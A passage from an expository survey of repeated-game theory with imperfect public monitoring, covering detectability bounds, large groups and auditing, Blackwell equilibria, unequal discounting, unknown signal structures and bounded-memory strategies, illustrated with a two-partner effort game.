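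With a product structure, this theorem and the earlier bound are easy to compare because both depend on how detectable each player's own deviations are. Shirking is just as detectable in version A as in version B, but no PPE of version A gives a total above 3.5, since the partners can't tell who shirked. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a more general theorem for such games, which requires that deviations by different players be sufficiently distinguishable. With a product structure, individual detectability guarantees this. Private strategies also add no payoffs if every signal is always possible, so a bound on all Nash equilibria and a folk theorem for PPE apply to the same set of payoffs.

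The two results leave a wide range of cases open. Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate the gap for a prisoner's dilemma with very short periods and separate signals, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 1. To average 0.9 each, the players need a ratio of at least 2, and a ratio of 339 is enough. Part of this gap arises because the general bound does not take into account the details of the game. The rest arises because the bound does not accurately measure how hard it is to get close to the frontier, and this part grows as the target payoff approaches 1.

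The theorem also explains what happens when periods get shorter. With either news or normally distributed signals, detectability and 1 − δ (about rΔ) both fall in proportion to Δ, so the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ approaches a positive limit that depends on r. For example, if each partner's own successes arrive at a rate of 0.5 a month when she works and 0.1 when she shirks, the limit is (0.4)²/(0.5r) = 0.32/r. If complaints about her arrive at a rate of 0.1 when she works and 0.5 when she shirks, it is 1.6/r. Bad news is five times as informative by this measure, but sufficiently patient partners can also cooperate with good news if each partner's news is separate.

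### Larger groups

Larger groups do not always need better information. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) begins with a signal that reveals only whether anybody defected. If all the others cooperate, each player's choice determines the signal, so the patience needed to deter defection does not depend on group size. But suppose each player defects by mistake one time in a hundred. In a group of 1,000, the chance that none of the other 999 does so in a given period is about 0.00004, so any one player's choice almost never affects the signal.

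Their general model includes noise of this kind. Each player's action leads to an individual outcome, such as success or failure on her own task. The outcomes are independent across players, every outcome is possible whatever the player does, and the public signal depends only on the outcomes. Channel capacity, a measure from information theory, gives the total amount of information in the signal. This capacity, C, is the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the individual outcomes that seeing the signal can bring. C is at most the natural logarithm of the number of possible signal values, so a signal with two values has a capacity of at most log 2, about 0.69.

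Because the outcomes are independent, the amounts of information that the signal carries about each of the N players add up to at most C. The detectability of a player's deviations is limited by the information about her outcome, so average detectability is at most a constant times C/N. Combining this with the bound on incentives shows that cooperation is impossible if

(1 − δ)N / C

is large. With a market price or another aggregate signal whose capacity stays bounded as the group grows, 1/(1 − δ) must therefore grow at least in proportion to N. Online ratings avoid this problem because every seller has her own, so C grows along with N.

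The result concerns players' average incentive to deviate, so a few players may still have strong incentives. For example, if one seller chooses quality and thousands of buyers decide whether to buy, only the seller is tempted to deviate from the efficient outcome. Monitoring her alone accurately is enough, however many buyers there are.

Random auditing comes close to making the best use of limited information. In each period, every player's outcome becomes public with some small probability, independently of the others, and otherwise nothing about her is revealed. This is a product structure, and Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for it when

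(1 − δ)N log(N) / C

tends to zero. Suppose a group of 1,000 audits 50 members per period on average, so each member expects an audit once every 20 periods. Ignoring constants, cooperation is impossible if players look ahead much less than 20 periods, and the folk theorem applies if they look ahead much more than 20 × log(1,000), or about 140.

The factor log(N) arises because the proof tracks each player's rewards and penalties over long blocks of periods. At the start of each block, a public draw selects the players' target payoffs for that block, with probabilities that settle their balances from the previous one. If any player's balance becomes unusually large, the players abandon the plan for the rest of the block. This is more likely to happen in a larger group, so the blocks must be longer. With a product structure, each balance can depend only on signals about that player, so nobody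 can push another player's balance over the limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether the theorem holds without a product structure. The usual proof with a ball would require more patience, with a factor of N instead of log(N), because small changes in many players' payoffs add up to a large move.

Collective punishment works much less well. If all continuation payoffs lie on a single line, as they do in strongly symmetric equilibria, cooperation in a large group requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow almost exponentially with N. The best collective scheme punishes everyone when too few members succeed, and it fails for the same reason as the cutoff for noisy prices. More information does not help, because all that matters is whether the group is punished. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a cartel that penalizes members individually, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which monitors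 the sales of each of its more than 7,000 members. A producer who breaks the rules can face fines and lose syrup or even the farm, while the others carry on as before.

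## Equilibria that do not depend on exact knowledge of discounting or signals

At δ = 5/6, the partners in version B can work or shirk according to each other's last signals because both are exactly indifferent between working and shirking. They would always want to work if δ were 0.84 and always want to shirk if it were 0.83.

In the folk theorem, the equilibrium strategies can depend on the discount factor δ, so the players have to know δ to choose the right ones. The theorem also assumes that they all discount equally and know the probability of every signal.

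### One strategy for every high discount factor

Cavounidis and colleagues look for equilibrium strategies that do not require exact knowledge of δ. They call a profile a Blackwell PPE if there is some threshold below 1 such that the profile is a PPE whenever all players' discount factors, which may differ, are above it. The name comes from David Blackwell, who in 1962 studied the same requirement for a single decision-maker.

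If δ reflects the chance that a relationship will continue, players may have only a vague idea of its value. The requirement also suits players that are groups, such as firms or countries, because members who differ in patience can all agree that the strategy is optimal if they are all patient enough.

Playing a static Nash equilibrium forever easily passes this test. So does grim trigger in version B, although its payoff falls to 0 as δ approaches 1.

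### Why players can rarely mix

Suppose a player mixes between two actions after some public history. Let d₀ be the difference between their payoffs today, and d_t the difference they make to her expected payoff t periods later. She is willing to mix only if

d₀ + δd₁ + δ²d₂ + … = 0.

Because the strategies are fixed, the difference in expected payoff between the two actions in each period does not depend on δ. If she is willing to mix at every δ in some interval, the discounted sum of these differences is a power series in δ that equals zero throughout the interval, so all its coefficients are zero. The two actions therefore give her the same payoff today and the same expected payoff in every later period. Cavounidis and colleagues call equality of today's payoffs myopic indifference.

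In the partnership, shirking always gives a player a payoff 1 higher today than working does, so no player can mix in a Blackwell equilibrium. This rules out the private strategies in version C and the small gain from mixing in Cavounidis and colleagues' example.

With noisy signals and no public draw, players in a Blackwell PPE choose either a pure profile or a static Nash equilibrium after every public history, for almost all payoffs and signal distributions. Suppose a player mixes between two actions that give her the same payoff today, but the profile is not a static equilibrium. Some player could then gain today by deviating, so later play has to depend on today's signal to deter the deviation. The mixing player's two actions generally produce different signal distributions, and so different expected payoffs in the first later period in which play depends on the signal. These payoffs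 could be equal only by one of countably many numerical coincidences, each of which has probability zero if one draws the signal distributions at random.

When actions are observed, players avoid this problem by ignoring which of her equally good actions a player chose, while still punishing other deviations.

Restricting mixing can make punishments much weaker. In the version of the hand game where raising a hand lowers a player's payoff by 0.3, players 1 and 2 are never myopically indifferent, so they cannot randomise. Player 3 can then always guess correctly and gets a payoff of 1, although ordinary equilibria may hold her payoff close to 4/9.

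### The folk theorem that survives

With a product structure and a public draw, players can use some mixed profiles that are not static equilibria. The lower bound on player i's payoff comes from the score program with a weight of −1 on her, restricted to profiles at which every player who mixes is myopically indifferent. This bound, her adjusted minimax payoff, is at most her worst static Nash payoff, because static equilibria satisfy the restriction.

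The bound can depend on how accurate the signal about player i is. Sometimes the punishers are indifferent only if player i plays something other than her best reply, so she must be rewarded for playing it. If the signal about her is noisy, she would sometimes receive the reward even after deviating, so the reward has to be larger, which raises her payoff.

Cavounidis and colleagues prove that no Blackwell PPE gives a player less than her adjusted minimax payoff. If individual full rank also holds, every vector in the interior of the set of feasible payoffs that satisfy these bounds is a Blackwell PPE payoff at every δ close enough to 1. The strategies that achieve a vector exactly for a given δ remain an equilibrium at all higher ones, though their payoffs may differ slightly there. In version B, shirking is a pure minimax action, so the theorem covers the same region as the ordinary folk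 theorem.

The proof starts with strategies that remain an equilibrium for every discount factor in a small interval around some δ. For pure actions, slightly larger rewards and punishments are enough to ensure this. In version B, for example, a transfer of 2.6 instead of 2.5 makes a player strictly prefer to work, and a small change in δ does not reverse that preference.

Mixed actions are harder to support when δ is not known exactly. Suppose a punisher has two actions that give her the same payoff today. One always produces a medium signal, and the other produces a low or a high signal with equal probability. If her continuation payoffs after low, medium and high signals are 1, 2 and 3, both actions give her an expected continuation payoff of 2, so she is willing to mix. If δ changes, she may no longer be indifferent, because the continuation play that gave her 2 may not be worth the same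 as an equal chance of the plays that gave her 1 and 3.

The public draw removes this difference. After a medium signal, the players toss a fair coin to choose between the continuation payoffs of 1 and 3. Both actions then lead to the same lottery over future play, so she is indifferent at every δ. In general, the players replace each of her continuation payoffs with a lottery that has the same average but gives only the highest or the lowest payoff. Two actions with the same expected continuation payoff then give the same chance of the highest payoff.

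This works because the signals are independent and each depends on only one player's action. Future play depends on everyone's continuation payoffs, but a punisher's choice does not affect the other players' lotteries. Without a product structure, her two actions could give her the same expected payoff but different chances of rewarding somebody else, and so lead to different future play.

The players can extend the equilibrium to every higher δ by using the public draw to restart their strategies with probability p after each period, ignoring all earlier history. Today's action then affects later play only until the next restart, so a player with discount factor δ has the same incentives as one with discount factor δ(1 − p) and no restarts. If the original strategies form an equilibrium for every δ between 0.88 and 0.92, adding restarts with probability 0.1 gives an equilibrium for every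 δ above about 0.98.

Restarts can also prevent the collapse of cooperation. If the partners in version B shirk after the first bad signal about either of them but restart with probability 0.3 after each period, their strategies form an equilibrium at every δ above about 0.93. As δ approaches 1, each partner's payoff approaches 1.39 instead of 0.

Cavounidis and colleagues prove another version without a public draw, using signals to decide when to restart. It requires pairwise full rank at every pure profile, and a profile from which any player's deviation makes some set of outcomes less likely. In version B, that profile can be EE, since shirking by either partner makes two good signals less likely. The lower bound in their theorem is the smaller of a player's pure minimax payoff and her worst static Nash payoff.

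### Players who discount at different rates

If players know that they discount differently, they can gain by trading payoffs over time. Suppose the discount factor is 0.98 for player 1 and 0.99 for player 2. For 69 periods, player 1 shirks while player 2 works, and after that both work. Those 69 periods make up three quarters of the weight in player 1's average payoff but only half in player 2's. Player 1 therefore averages about 2.75 and player 2 about 0.5. With equal discount factors, player 1 could get at most 2.5 if player 2 got 0.5.

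*Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that such trades usually make the feasible set larger than V. It also shows that some trades cannot be part of an equilibrium, however patient the players are, even though both players average more than their minimax payoffs. For example, the partners could play SE for 69 periods and ES forever after. Their average payoffs would be about 2 and 1, but after the switch player 1 would expect −1 in every period and would stop working.

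Sugaya's (2015) *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs* extends the folk theorem for unequal discounting to noisy public signals and any number of players. As all the discount factors approach 1 with the ratios of the players' discount rates fixed, the set of PPE payoffs converges to the set of payoffs from plans that never give a player a continuation payoff below her minimax payoff.

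The same conditions on signals and dimension suffice as with equal discounting: pairwise full rank at every pure profile, individual full rank for the punishers at minimax profiles, and a full-dimensional V*. Under a product structure, individual full rank at one profile implies both rank conditions, because each player's signal depends only on her own action. The theorem therefore applies to version B. If player 1's discount rate is always twice player 2's, sufficiently patient partners can achieve payoffs close to (2.75, 0.5) despite the noisy signals.

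The score program has to change, however. Moving an amount K of continuation payoff from player 1 to the more patient player 2 raises the total payoff today by (δ₂ − δ₁)K, so the score would be unbounded without a limit on K. Sugaya therefore also requires the payoffs in the program to lie in the set being sought, and takes the largest set that satisfies this requirement. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that this does not give a way to compute the set. When actions are observed, they use linear programs to find which payoffs are possible for some combination of discount factors.

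Unequal discounting can also help when the players' stage-game payoffs are always equal. Sugaya reports that Guéron, Lamadon and Thomas proved a folk theorem for the three-player matching game with observed actions and unequal discount factors. The players value the same sequence of payoffs differently, so they can reward a punisher without giving her victim an equal reward. Whether this works with noisy public signals is an open question.

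### When players do not know the signal probabilities

Partners may know that effort makes success more likely without knowing by how much. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) studies games in which chance determines a state before play begins and no player observes it. The state can affect payoffs, signal probabilities or both. A perfect public ex post equilibrium is a profile of public strategies that forms a PPE in every possible state. Whether a profile meets this definition therefore does not depend on players' beliefs about the state, but players can still learn from the signals and play differently in different states.

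Their folk theorem allows a different target payoff vector in each state, provided it is feasible in that state and gives every player more than her minimax payoff there. Besides the usual rank and dimension conditions, the theorem requires statewise full rank. For any two states and any players i and j, possibly the same player, there must be a profile at which the signals distinguish the two states even if i deviates in the first and j in the second. Formally, the |A_i| + |A_j| signal distributions produced by i's actions in the first state and j's actions in the second must be linearly independent.

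A product structure helps distinguish players but not states. In version B, statewise full rank requires a rank of 4, but the matrix for player 1 in one state and player 2 in another has rank at most 3 for any signal probabilities.

Suppose player 2's effort produces a good signal with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.7 in the other, while shirking produces one with probability 0.5 in both. In the 0.9 state, she can shirk half the times she is supposed to work, and her signals will look exactly as they would if she worked every time in the 0.7 state. Her partner will then respond in the same way, and she will save half the cost of effort. If both partners always work in the 0.7 state, which gives her 2, she must therefore get at least 2.5 in the 0.9 state, so the partners cannot choose her payoffs in the two states separately.

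Fudenberg and Yamamoto give a similar example with a shared signal, in which equilibrium payoffs remain bounded away from efficiency. Another public signal that depended only on the state would solve the problem in version B, because player 2 could not imitate it. Fudenberg and Yamamoto also prove a folk theorem for payoffs above those of a static equilibrium that remains an equilibrium in every state, and this theorem needs weaker conditions on the signals.

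Sugaya and Yamamoto (2019), in *Common Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, prove a folk theorem for ex post equilibria when players learn about the state from private signals. Their result holds for almost all signal distributions. *Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments* (2026) requires strategies to remain an equilibrium whatever sequence of stage games the players face.

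### Slightly private signals and bounded memory

The standard construction also assumes that all players see the same signal. If one player misreads it, the players may disagree about whether they should be cooperating. Under grim trigger, a single misreading can cause disagreement for many periods. Strategies with bounded memory, which depend only on the last T periods, limit how long a misreading can matter.

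Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, prove a folk theorem with such strategies. The players alternate between long phases of ordinary play and shorter communication phases, in which they use their actions to signal the continuation payoffs to aim for next. They can then forget how they arrived at those payoffs. The required memory T is finite at each δ but, in this construction, grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

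The players must have no reason to misreport the continuation payoffs. With two players, neither wants to announce that she should receive her lowest payoff, so each must be able to hold the other to the lowest payoff in the set if their reports disagree. This requires a point in the set that is worst for both players. The point is a corner, but the players can deliver it if it gives both of them more than a static Nash equilibrium does. The two-player theorem therefore covers only payoffs above those of a static equilibrium, while the theorem for more players covers payoffs above the minimax. In version B, the two bounds are the same.

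The theorem requires a public draw and linearly independent signal distributions across all action profiles, so there must be at least as many outcomes as action profiles. This condition is usually much stronger than pairwise full rank, but with a product structure, individual full rank is enough to satisfy it. Version B meets the condition with four profiles and four pairs of signals.

Hörner and Olszewski then extend their result to private signals that are almost public, meaning that the players nearly always see the same signal. But their strategies make players exactly indifferent during the communication phases, so the strategies can remain an equilibrium when signals are slightly private but fail to be one when δ is uncertain.

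Independence has the opposite effect if it makes players' observations unrelated. Suppose each partner in version B saw only the signal about the other. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome would then be permanent shirking. Nobody can mix in the first period, and a partner learns nothing from her signal about what the other has seen. She therefore expects the same behaviour from the other whatever her signal was, and would let her next action depend on it only if she were indifferent between working and shirking. She cannot be indifferent at every high δ, so neither partner ever responds to a signal, and both shirk. With a known δ, players can use exact indifference to cooperate, and Matsushima proved a folk theorem for this kind of prisoner's dilemma in 2004.
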